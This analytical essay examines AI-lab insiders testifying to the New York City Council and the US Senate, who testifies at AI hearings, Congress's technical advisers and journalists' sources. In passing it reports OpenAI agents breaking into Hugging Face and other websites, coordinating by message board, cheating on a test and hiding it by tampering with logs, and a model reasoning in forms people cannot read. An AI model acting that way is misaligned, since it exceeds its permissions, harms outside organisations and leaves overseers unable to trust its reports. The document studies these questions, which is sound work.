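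Coxon testified on 5 October at the request of the council's speaker, Julie Menin, as the council considered ten AI bills. Stan (2026) reports in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* that he came voluntarily and in person, while Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, testified remotely and under subpoena.

A subpoena can help a witness who has signed an NDA, because NDAs commonly allow disclosures that the law compels. Neither Kokotajlo nor Turner seems to have used a subpoena to reveal anything confidential. Menin also invited current and former lab staff to come forward privately, which might suit people who have more to reveal but would risk more by testifying in public.

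Turner, the researcher mentioned earlier, gave the most detailed account of a decision. His proposal on military AI was still with senior DeepMind staff when Google signed its Pentagon deal. He had already told this story in an essay in July, so the council could have read it without calling him. But Google sent a policy executive to the same hearing, so council members could also ask for the company's version.

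Kokotajlo's most specific evidence came from OpenAI's public disclosure that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. He noted that the agents had "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations" beforehand. He had left OpenAI more than two years before the break-in, so a professor who had read the disclosure could have made the same point.

Menin said before the hearing that "whistleblowers are why the world learned of the potential dangers of AI" (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*). That gives whistleblowers too much credit. Philosophers and computer scientists had described the dangers long before, and OpenAI itself disclosed what its agents had done to Hugging Face.

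Working at a lab also doesn't seem to settle how great the danger is, since people with similar access evidently reach very different conclusions. Coxon thought humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on its current path, and Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three. Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. The three were answering slightly different questions.

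Menin also asked the company representatives for an estimate. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI replied that she didn't know, and that even a 1% chance of catastrophe would be unacceptable, according to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Menin called this "flippant at best". But Coxon's and Turner's figures were also personal judgements, and a witness who admits having no good estimate may be more accurate than one who offers a number.

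### What Saunders and Kokotajlo added

William Saunders testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 17 September 2024, seven months after leaving OpenAI. His most valuable claim was that for long periods, flaws in OpenAI's access controls would have let him or hundreds of other employees steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. Only an insider was likely to know that. OpenAI does not seem to have confirmed or refuted it publicly. Leopold Aschenbrenner had separately described warning OpenAI's board about weak security, though he too was a former employee in dispute with the company.

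Saunders also said OpenAI had repeatedly put releases ahead of rigorous testing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had cut the time for some safety tests from months to days, which supports him, though its sources were anonymous. He also warned that OpenAI's newest model showed early signs of being able to help experts reproduce a biological threat, but the company had published this itself a few days earlier. In July 2025, as a precaution, OpenAI began treating one of its models as highly capable in biology. Saunders thought AI that matches human abilities might arrive in as little as three years, a period that doesn't end until September 2027.

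Kokotajlo's forecasts are a harder case, because he made some of his most successful ones before he joined OpenAI. In 2021, the year before OpenAI hired him, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about the future of AI. His group credits it with anticipating models that reason step by step, sweeping limits on AI chip exports, and training runs that cost $100 million.

After Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he and four co-authors published *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In one of its two endings, humanity loses control. Most of the co-authors had never worked at a frontier lab, and much of the argument extrapolates from public trends. The group has since revised its dates, and nobody can judge the central forecast until 2027 is over. Kokotajlo may have learned at OpenAI how a lab makes decisions, and having worked there made readers more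 likely to take him seriously. But his record before he joined suggests that a good forecaster does not need to work at a lab.

### Why giving up money makes a witness more credible

Someone who profits from giving a warning might give it whether or not they believe it, so the warning is weak evidence of their beliefs. It is stronger evidence when giving it costs them money, because people who don't believe the warning have less reason to accept the loss.

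Coxon could have collected his first Anthropic shares by staying quiet for another two months, but he resigned before any of his equity vested. He has not published its value, but the self-reported figures cited earlier imply that a typical Anthropic engineer earns about $140,000 in equity in six months. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, criticised much of what Coxon did but thought that resigning before his equity vested protected him from the charge of making millions from Anthropic while telling others not to.

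An invented example shows how far this should persuade a legislator. She thinks a researcher who predicts catastrophe is equally likely to be sincere or to want attention. She also thinks that 20% of sincere researchers would resign before their equity vested, compared with 2% of attention-seekers. When she learns that he did so, her estimate that he is sincere should rise from 50% to 91%:

0.5 × 0.2 ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.91

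The money a researcher lost is much better evidence that he is sincere than that his prediction is correct. Suppose that predictions like his come true 30% of the time when the researcher is sincere and 20% of the time when the researcher wants attention. If the lost money raises a listener's estimate that he is sincere from 50% to 90%, her estimate that the prediction is correct rises only from 25% to 29%.

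People who give up money to speak are also likely to hold unusually strong opinions. If a thousand employees estimate the danger and their guesses vary widely, those who resign in protest will tend to have guessed highest. The average of all thousand guesses might be closer to the truth, but the public mostly hears from the few who left.

One of the New York bills could make it harder to judge a witness's sincerity. It would give whistleblowers who report an AI company's violation part of any fine the city recovers, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). The reward might persuade people who can't afford to lose their jobs to speak, but it would also give them a financial reason to accuse a company. That motive matters less if they bring documents an investigator can check. Coxon would probably have received nothing,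 since he reported danger but no violation.

### Weaknesses of insider witnesses

Forlini complained that Coxon offered no proof, emails or specific examples that regulators could act on. She quoted another journalist, Ian Krietzberg, who said Coxon was "not blowing the whistle on either OpenAI or Anthropic" because he revealed no non-public information about them. Confidentiality may explain some of the missing detail, since an employee who publishes internal emails can expect a lawsuit. But Coxon had said he saw no compromise on safety at Anthropic, so he may have had no emails showing one. Forlini conceded that Coxon's lack of detail might make it easier for colleagues to speak, because they would feel less pressure to prove everything.

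An insider's knowledge also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one on 28 August 2026, according to Nolan. Coxon had left for Anthropic months earlier, so he could not have known about it first-hand. The last column below assumes, for illustration, that half of what an insider knows becomes outdated every six months.

| Witness | Time between leaving the lab and testifying | Knowledge still current (invented rate) |
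|---|---|---|
| Coxon (New York, on Anthropic) | 1 month | 89% |
| Turner (New York) | 4 months | 63% |
| Saunders (US Senate) | 7 months | 45% |
| Kokotajlo (New York) | 30 months | 3% |

Some kinds of insider knowledge probably lose their value more slowly than this rate implies. Turner's account of how Google handled his proposal will be just as useful in five years to someone who wants to know how the company treats internal objections. Details about a particular model may be worthless by then.

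Former employees may also be angry. Turner told the council that he "felt ashamed" of working at Google, and someone who feels that way may describe its managers unfairly. Coxon shows less sign of a grudge. When Amodei proposed a slowdown four days after the resignation, Coxon called it "great" on national television. A resentful witness can still be right, and a committee can ask for records where they exist.

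Coxon kept his OpenAI equity, which gave him a reason to stay quiet, because the slowdown he called for would probably have lowered the value of both OpenAI and Anthropic. He could in theory gain if customers and investors left Anthropic for OpenAI, but he attacked OpenAI in the same posts.

His dependence on media attention is harder to dismiss. paddo notes that the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before his first post, and he gave more interviews the same day. Yet he told ABC News that he "wasn't actually hoping for any big response". Arranging an interview is a normal way to publicise a resignation and doesn't make the warning false, but it doesn't fit well with that remark.

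Attention also depends heavily on luck and timing. Lichtenberg argues that Coxon's posts could have spread partly because people kept seeing others repeat them, a process that amplifies both true and false warnings. The council's hearing lasted ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*, but Fortune and The Next Web put the former insiders in their headlines. A legislature that chooses witnesses because they are currently famous may overlook people who know more.

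### Is it worth joining a lab in order to speak later?

These cases offer some support for the plan. Saunders's evidence about security and Coxon's about unchecked code were useful, and an outsider was unlikely to provide either. Having worked at a lab also gave all three men a larger audience than most academics get.

But none of the three clearly joined a lab in order to testify about it. Coxon was an ordinary researcher who spent three years making models more capable. If he is right about the danger, that work may have done harm that his testimony has to make up for. Kokotajlo comes closest to a critic who joined and later spoke out, but his forecasts rely the least on inside knowledge. Most insiders never speak out. Of the roughly 30 people on OpenAI's team for future AI, only about a quarter are known to have left and criticised the company.

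Legislators need witnesses from inside the labs, but those witnesses don't have to be former outside critics. The labs already employ thousands of people who joined for the pay or the research, as Coxon may have done, and better legal protection could persuade more of them to talk. An outside critic who joins a lab becomes one more potential whistleblower among thousands, but immediately leaves the much smaller group of independent experts.

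Joining a lab in order to speak publicly later makes most sense for someone whose job would show them things that ordinary engineers rarely see, such as unpublished safety tests or the handling of an incident. They would also need the expertise to recognise a problem and a written agreement that lets them report it. Even then, they should plan to speak soon after leaving, while they still know more than the public does.

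## Do legislatures still have independent technical witnesses?

The US Senate still hears from people outside industry who can judge a frontier model. They made seven of the 22 witness appearances at six major AI hearings between 2023 and 2026, though two of those hearings had no such witness.

### Studies of who testifies

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) examined the six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She sorted the witnesses by affiliation, then went through 15 hours of testimony a few lines at a time, looking for recurring claims.

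The technology industry was the largest group among the witnesses, but Leach goes too far in describing them as "overwhelmingly" from it. At one point she counts ten of sixteen participants as industry, but her appendix lists 21 witnesses, of whom eight (38%) belonged only to that industry. Including three people she places partly in industry, such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, brings the total to 11 (52%).

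She also argues that senators repeated the industry's claims without its qualifications. Sam Altman told them in May 2023 that AI might one day help to cure cancer but could not do so yet. Two months later, the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Another of her examples is weaker. Senator Cory Booker and an NVIDIA executive both described AI as a genie out of the bottle, but Booker did so four months earlier, so he can't have got the image from the executive's testimony.

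Two larger studies cover every subject that Congress considers. *How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, covers 74,082 committee hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018, or about ten per hearing. The data end before most politicians had heard of a frontier lab, but researchers could use the same method to track AI witnesses over time.

In the draft study *Academic Utilization and Issue Novelty*, Dye used software to estimate how new each issue was in hearings from 1969 to 2021, based on the hearings' descriptions. Academics made up a larger share of witnesses when an issue was new than after it had matured. Dye's explanation is that academics have often studied a problem before it becomes urgent, because universities reward research whether or not politicians want it. If he is right, we should expect academics' share of witnesses at AI hearings to shrink as the issue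 matures, even if the labs never hire any of them.

### Six Senate hearings

The count below covers three Judiciary subcommittee hearings in 2023 and one in 2024, a Commerce Committee hearing in 2025, and a Homeland Security subcommittee hearing in 2026. It leaves out two of the hearings Leach studied, on journalism and election deepfakes, because they had little to do with frontier models.

The witness names for the Judiciary hearings come from the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the printed record of the May 2023 session; the committee's online witness lists for July 2023 and September 2024; and Miller's *Transcript* (2023). The Senate Commerce Committee listed its own witnesses. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) covers the latest hearing.

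| Hearing | Lab employee | Other industry | Former lab employee | Academic | Nonprofit | Government | Outside industry and able to judge a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023, rules for AI | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Gary Marcus |
| July 2023, principles for regulation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell |
| September 2023, legislation | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | None |
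| September 2024, insiders' perspectives | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Margaret Mitchell, William Saunders |
| May 2025, the "AI race" | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| September 2026, rogue AI agents | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Marius Hobbhahn, Chris Painter |
| Total | 3 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 7 |

The last column includes anyone outside industry who has done research on AI systems or leads an organisation that tests them. It omits Daniel Kokotajlo, who testified in 2026, because he is mainly a forecaster. Including him would raise the total to eight. Some other categories are debatable too. Helen Toner of Georgetown University counts as an academic although she had sat on OpenAI's board, and Microsoft counts as other industry although it also trains models.

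Six hearings can show a pattern at most. Technical witnesses from outside industry held 32% of the places at these hearings. Leaving out the 2025 hearing would raise that share to 39%, while adding the hearings on journalism and deepfakes would lower it to 23%, because the only technical witnesses there ran companies.

Professors and other university staff held four of the nine places in 2023 but only two of the 13 since. Those two were Toner, who studies policy, and Paul Ohm, a law professor. Since 2023, the witnesses from outside industry who could evaluate an AI model have all been former lab employees or people who run testing organisations. This pattern fits Dye's theory, but we would also see it if labs had hired the professors whom senators might have called.

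The change affects how independent the witnesses are, because former employees and third-party evaluators usually have a duty of confidentiality, while Bengio, Marcus and Russell could say whatever they knew about the labs. On a strict definition that excludes anyone with such a duty, the last clearly independent technical witnesses in the table testified in July 2023.

But the newer witnesses could tell senators things a professor could not. Painter, the president of METR, described what his organisation had learned about the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents during a cybersecurity test, and roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Painter said the agents had also found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs.

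### Who chooses the witnesses?

The committee's chair usually has the most influence over the witness list, so the list reflects what the chair wanted to discuss as well as who was available. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025) lists the hearing's stated purpose as examining how "removing regulatory barriers" could speed up innovation. Senator Ted Cruz invited Altman and executives from Microsoft, the chip designer AMD and the data-centre company CoreWeave. Bengio, Russell and Saunders had all testified to the Senate by then, so a shortage of independent experts does not explain their absence from this hearing.

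Many AI hearings don't need anyone who can evaluate an AI model. An analyst at the R Street Institute, a think tank, testified at three House hearings in three months, on competition with China, whether states or the federal government should regulate algorithms, and the government's own use of AI. The witnesses at a June 2026 House hearing on AI and cybersecurity were a policy analyst and representatives of Google, an association of frontier labs and a security company (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). The committee may have wanted people who defend computer networks, but most of its witnesses had a commercial interest in the answers.

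Witnesses can also turn down a committee's invitation. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the 2026 hearing on rogue agents, said that Altman had declined to appear. Two months earlier, Altman was due to meet Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, according to *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat* (Stanciuc, 2026). A senator may learn a lot from a private meeting, but outsiders get no transcript to check for mistakes.

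Independent experts also advise legislators in private. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reported plans for a bipartisan session that September with Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. None of them appears in the table, so a count of public hearings understates how much independent advice the Senate gets. It also leaves out a lot of industry advice. When Representative Ro Khanna held a closed academic roundtable on AI in 2024, most participants had ties to the technology industry, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs*.

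The mix of witnesses may change again in 2027. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes promises from incoming committee chairs to investigate AI companies. Senator Ed Markey suggested that Congress would issue many subpoenas. A subpoena could compel Altman to testify, but senators would need their own advisers to judge whether his answers were complete.

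### Congress's own technical staff

Congress once employed its own technical advisers at the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which studied new technologies for more than twenty years until the Republican majority under Newt Gingrich closed it in 1995. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Moran (2026) wants Congress to rebuild its "technical brain trust". At the first of the six hearings, Senator Richard Durbin said that Congress was "not designed for" rapid technological change.

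Other offices have taken over parts of OTA's work. The Congressional Research Service writes briefings for members, and in 2019 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) set up a team for science and technology. Fellowships such as those run by TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science place technical experts in congressional offices, usually for about a year. A fellow can help a senator prepare questions for a lab's chief executive, but may have left by the time the senator's committee drafts a bill. The British Parliament has a small science office, and the European Parliament has a panel that commissions studies of new technologies.

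Public officials can learn a lot about AI models without help from the labs. In November 2026, CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* reported that government watchdogs had asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to plan a terrorist attack in the United States. All four produced proposals. Senator Maggie Hassan, who will chair the Homeland Security Committee, began preparing hearings on the results. But the investigators were testing products that anyone can use, so they could not have studied a model still inside a lab the same way.

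In autumn 2026, five House members from both parties introduced the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act, which would give Congress a technology office again (release reprinted in ARLnow, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition*, 2026). The bill follows earlier attempts to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment (Will, *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*, 2026).

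The case for the bill is that members of Congress should not have to rely only on a company's account of its own product, which the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) calls "the sparknotes from a salesman". A permanent office that worked for Congress, rather than for a company or the president, could track what each lab had told members and notice when a new answer contradicted an old one.

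Members of Congress might not use a new Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) argues that a new OTA would last only if members brought it their questions early and kept coming back. A senator who has already decided to oppose regulation has little reason to ask for a study that might support it. The new office would also have to work faster than the old one, whose major studies often took more than a year, because a lab may release several models in that time.

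### Government AI institutes

The British and American governments have set up institutes that test advanced models. Some technical staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) previously held senior posts at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. AISI says it has a special structure within government so that it can work like a startup. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The US government also has AI specialists elsewhere. *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at AI Hearing* points to the Energy Department's national laboratories, which have three of the world's fastest supercomputers.

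Governments struggle to match the labs' pay. The main US civil-service scale stops just below $200,000 a year, while the self-reported figures cited earlier put median pay for an Anthropic engineer at about $557,000. A few researchers can earn far more. Meta reportedly offered one of them $250 million over four years (*Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, Schneier on Security), enough to pay more than 300 civil servants at the top of the scale for the same period. Such offers are rare, and pay does not decide every case. Jade Leung, for example, took a large pay cut to join AISI from OpenAI. Pay probably matters most to people with a mortgage and no savings from an earlier job at a lab.

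It is unclear how many staff the institutes have lost to the labs. Of the departures described earlier, Jasmine Wang left AISI for OpenAI, while Geoffrey Irving left to found a nonprofit. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving called the institute his favourite job to date, which suggests that it can offer researchers something besides money. Annual figures on how many technical staff leave, and where they go, would show whether the institute is a source of independent experts or mainly trains people who then join a lab.

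Even a well-staffed institute works for the government rather than the legislature. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (September 2026) announced that Leung would also advise the government's AI Taskforce on security. Ministers can therefore draw on her expertise, but British civil servants who appear before a parliamentary committee speak on behalf of ministers, so a committee that suspects the government of being too friendly to a lab can't treat them as independent. None of the 22 witnesses in the Senate count came from government.

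### Three different shortages

People who complain that lawmakers lack technical advice may be describing any of three problems, each of which needs a different remedy.

| Problem | What a committee would notice | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too few experts | Qualified people are too busy to help, or all work for labs | Train more people and pay them better outside the labs |
| Experts lack access to current models | Witnesses can't answer questions about an unreleased system or an incident inside a lab | Require labs to admit outside testers and let them report to lawmakers |
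| Legislators don't invite the experts | Qualified people are available, but the witness list is full of executives | Change how committees choose witnesses, or give members their own technical office |

A shortage of experts is unlikely to be the reason a Senate hearing lacks an independent technical witness. Even if only one in ten of the roughly 600 full-time technical safety researchers were independent and good at explaining things, a committee that needs two witnesses could choose from 60. A shortage would affect less visible work sooner, such as checking a paragraph of a bill for an aide by the next morning. City councils and state legislatures may run short even sooner, because testifying to them brings an expert less attention than testifying to the US Senate.

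Lack of access is easier to demonstrate. When a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report, the company would not hand over the full version. Recruiting more professors would not have changed that. Kokotajlo had the same problem at the 2026 hearing, more than two years after leaving OpenAI. In his *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he relied on a public statement by Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, to describe how much the company's researchers now depend on AI. At the same hearing, Senator Andy Kim worried that many incidents involving AI agents may never become public.

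When a professor joins a lab, how much a legislature loses depends on whether it was using her advice and whether anyone else could provide it.

### Are independent professors enough?

Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, are the obvious examples of experts who have stayed outside the labs. Both understand how the systems work and were able to explain the risks to senators as early as 2023. Neither depends on a lab for his job. If a committee can call people like them, it may not matter much that less famous critics have joined Anthropic or OpenAI.

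Bengio also advises governments in writing. He led the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which any legislature can consult without waiting for him to be free. Its reviewers included 18 companies, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, and about 30 civil-society organisations. Company reviewers can correct mistakes about their own systems, but they also have a reason to ask for gentler wording. Outside reviewers can object if the wording becomes too gentle.

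Independence does not guarantee that a professor's claims are well supported or that senators will act on them. Russell told the subcommittee that AI matching human abilities could be worth at least $14 quadrillion, but Leach notes that Russell did not explain his evidence at the hearing. Russell and Bengio had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. At the hearing where they testified, Blumenthal acknowledged that some experts wanted a pause but said he didn't think it would happen.

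The main objection to relying on professors is that they usually know only what the labs have published. They can still help with many of lawmakers' questions. At the 2026 hearing, Ohm did not need access to OpenAI's models to explain how existing law might apply to a company whose agents break into someone else's computers, or to recommend strict liability (liability without proof of fault) when agents injure people or damage critical infrastructure.

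Other questions do need someone who has worked closely with the models. Senator Ruben Gallego asked Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, how long it would be before AI systems communicated in ways that people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. He said researchers had already seen one OpenAI model reason partly in a form they could not fully understand. An evaluator can sometimes find such behaviour before the public knows about it, while a professor might read about it afterwards.

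Congress could give government testers similar access. Hawley and Blumenthal have proposed a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems, and told congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The programme's testers could tell lawmakers about dangers that no professor would know of. But a professor could check their conclusions only if the government published the evidence or let outside reviewers see it.

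## Whom can journalists ask?

Journalists can easily find people to talk about AI, but few of those they quote study how the models work. *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, by Lüders, Promies and colleagues, examined 1,247 appearances by people quoted on language models in ten German newspapers and magazines between November 2022 and April 2024. Business and science each accounted for about 30%. Only 150 (12%) were by people who research how the technology works, what it does and where it fails. Twice as many were by people who build AI applications, mostly at AI or software companies.

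Counting academics overstates how much independent technical advice readers get. Scientists offered such advice in only 147 of their 372 appearances, and moral judgements in another 92. These figures are approximate because two people who classified the same speakers agreed less often than researchers usually want.

### Who gets quoted

Business sources outnumbered academic ones by a wider margin in some other countries. *Concentrated, Corporate, and Camouflaged* (Tuasikal, 2024) found more than four business sources for every academic at five Indonesian news sites. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) found that two-thirds of the people the New York Times quoted on AI in early 2024 worked in commercial technology.

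The lead was smaller in two studies of articles published before ChatGPT's release. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined 208 articles in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) examined 1,588 articles from eight Swiss, German, British and American newspapers.

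| Study | Coverage | What the percentages measure | Business | Academics | Government or politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zai and colleagues | Four countries, November 2020 to November 2022 | Viewpoints from people other than journalists | 36% | 31% | 9% |
| Vicsek and colleagues | Three US papers, July 2021 to June 2022 | Articles citing at least one such person | 75% | 64% (any expert outside a company) | 17% |
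| Lüders and colleagues | Ten German titles, November 2022 to April 2024 | Appearances by quoted people | 30% | 30% | 12% |
| Barakat | New York Times, January to March 2024 | People quoted | 67% | Part of the other 33% | Part of the other 33% |
| Tuasikal | Five Indonesian sites, January to June 2024 | Sources | 56% | 13% | 16% |

These studies can't show a trend, because they cover different countries and count different things. The counting method can also change the result greatly. In the study by Zai and colleagues, human readers attributed 3% of all viewpoints to politicians, but software counted politicians as 33% of the voices in the same articles. The software included politicians whose actions were reported, even if the article never quoted them.

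The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reports a 2018 British count in which a third of sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from academia. The samples in the table all end by June 2024, so they don't show whether journalists lost experts as safety researchers joined labs in 2025 and 2026.

Vicsek and colleagues found campaigners in only eight of the 208 American articles, and former employees of technology companies in 32. More than half of the articles that cited former employees focused mainly on AI's drawbacks, compared with about a third of those that cited independent experts. Former employees were thus already a regular source of criticism two years before the resignations at OpenAI.

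An article's tone also correlates with its sources. Of the American articles that cited only people with a stake in the product under discussion, 71% stressed its benefits, compared with 12% of those that cited nobody with a stake. The sources may not cause the tone, since a reporter writing about a product launch is likely to call the company and one writing about a wrongful arrest is likely to call a campaigner. Reporters who call a university don't always find a source without a stake, because some of the academics cited were describing systems they were developing themselves.

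Reporters can be critical without quoting a critic. Of the New York Times articles that cited only people with a stake in a product, 38% still stressed the drawbacks, because the journalists added their own objections. At the Wall Street Journal the figure was 7%. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers that found their coverage more critical than researchers had assumed. But a journalist's scepticism is a poor substitute for an expert's in judging whether a lab ran the right safety test.

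### How a job at a lab changes a source

A reporter who wants a professor's opinion can phone her. If she joins a lab, her employer will probably expect her to pass the call to its press office, which may send a prepared statement, offer a different employee or decline to comment. US labour law generally protects staff who talk to reporters about their pay and working conditions, but it may not protect those who warn that a model could endanger the public.

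Joe Carlsmith's agreement with Anthropic requires approval only for what he publishes about his work there. A reporter could still get his opinion on whether advanced AI is dangerous, but he may need approval to answer the questions he has become better able to answer since he joined, such as how Anthropic trains its model to behave.

Joining a lab can nevertheless make someone look more authoritative. Barakat found that the "experts" the New York Times quoted on what a technology could do typically worked in the industry. The newspaper usually presented people from universities and nonprofits as sceptics, regardless of what they had said. One article called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". Newspapers might therefore call a researcher an expert instead of a critic once she moves from a nonprofit to a lab, even if her opinions haven't changed.

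Many employees speak to reporters only if they are not named. Seven DeepMind scientists, for example, described the company's publication rules to the Financial Times on that condition. The reporter usually knows who such people are and can ask what they saw, whether they own shares and whether they were just passed over for promotion, but readers have to trust that the reporter asked.

Several unnamed sources are more convincing than one only if they know the facts independently. Suppose that a reporter thinks a rumour about a skipped safety test is as likely to be true as false, and that each of her sources gets such things right 80% of the time. One confirmation should raise her estimate to 80%, and a second to 94%:

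0.8² ÷ (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.94

If the second source heard the story from the first, her estimate should stay at 80%. She can ask each source how they know, but someone reading about "two people familiar with the matter" cannot.

Lüders and colleagues did not count people who supply only inside information, such as whistleblowers, as experts, because outsiders usually don't know such information exists and so can't ask for it. A reporter can call an expert on the morning a lab releases a model but has to wait for an insider to come forward.

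### How Vox used documents

Many of the people who knew about OpenAI's exit agreements had promised never to mention them. Kelsey Piper, who investigated the agreements for Vox in 2024, obtained the documents and could quote Daniel Kokotajlo by name because he had refused to sign. If she had relied on unnamed people's memories, OpenAI could have replied that they had misunderstood a complicated contract.

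The documents showed the threat to vested equity, the short deadlines and which executives had signed. Journalists had only people's word on whether OpenAI's later assurances were a change of policy and whether Sam Altman had known about the provision. The documents also could not show how many former employees had kept quiet because of them.

Leaking these papers was probably safer than leaking most company documents. OpenAI had given similar ones to many departing employees, so a copy did not necessarily identify who had shared it. Even people who leak nothing can suffer when a company looks for a source. For example, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October had to deny publicly that they were The Information's source on Astra.

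### Help for insiders who want to talk

Two of the people who criticised those dismissals in Fortune help insiders decide whether and how to come forward. One of them, Amber Scorah, co-founded Psst, a nonprofit that gives technology workers an encrypted "digital safe" for information they aren't ready to make public. If several people deposit material about the same problem, Psst can help them act together, so none of them has to be the only accuser.

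The chance of a match rises with the number of people who know about the problem. Suppose each of them has a one-in-five chance of making a deposit. The chance that at least two will do so is 26% if five people know and 93% if 20 know. A service like this should therefore work best for practices that many employees have seen, such as exit terms, and worst for a secret that only a few managers share.

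Karl Koch leads the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which runs Third Opinion, the anonymous question service described earlier. Before contacting a newspaper, an engineer could use it to find out whether a test result like the one that worries her is unusual. But the service needs outside experts who know enough about frontier models to answer, and labs are trying to hire the same people.

Neither group can release anyone from an NDA, so a source who goes to the press still takes the legal risk. Their value to journalism would be easier to judge if they published, without identifying anyone, how many lab employees they advised each year and how many of those later spoke to a reporter or regulator.

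### Have reporters lost their experts?

The coverage of Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 is good evidence that reporters have people to ask. Evan Hubinger, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, all safety researchers at Anthropic, backed him on social media under their own names. Lichtenberg reports that Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". A reporter could quote all three without going through a press office.

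But the employees chose the subject and the moment. They were confirming that people inside the labs feared a catastrophe, not answering a reporter's question about a particular test or release. Reporters need people they can call repeatedly, about dull subjects as well as frightening ones, and named insiders who post when they feel strongly don't fill that role, however many there are.

The organisations that AI models damage are another useful but less obvious source. As Turner, Scorah and Koch point out, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face only after Hugging Face announced the breach. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki, and the New York Times reported further incidents involving an Australian Medicare site and US government websites. OpenAI had kept at least one incident quiet for weeks before outside investigators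 found it. Altman acknowledged that the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked."

A company whose systems have been attacked may have records of the intrusion and engineers of its own, and it doesn't need a lab's permission to describe what happened. It may have reasons to play down weak security, so a reporter would still want an independent expert to examine its evidence. It also can't help with failures that happen only inside the lab, such as a model that cheats on an internal test.

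Some newsrooms now also consult AI models. Fortune disclosed that its journalists had used generative AI as a research tool for Lichtenberg's article about Coxon, and that an editor had checked the facts. A model can quickly explain a technical term, but a reporter who asks it to assess the company that built it is consulting another source with a tie to that company.

### Do resignations crowd out technical reporting?

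Lichtenberg's article about why Coxon's post spread so far dealt mainly with public opinion and politics. Lichtenberg noted that Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days of the post. These are reasonable subjects for a business journalist, but the article doesn't help readers judge whether Coxon was right.

As Turner, Scorah and Koch note, OpenAI acknowledged in its own paper on GPT-6 Astra that the model was harder to monitor. A computer scientist with no inside information could have explained to readers at the time what that meant and what evidence the paper gave. A newsroom with a single AI reporter may have had to choose between an article about the paper and one about the resignation.

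Still, the New York Times published its reports on the Australian and American websites about two weeks after Coxon resigned, so the attention he received didn't stop detailed investigation. That attention may even have given editors a reason to pay for more investigations.

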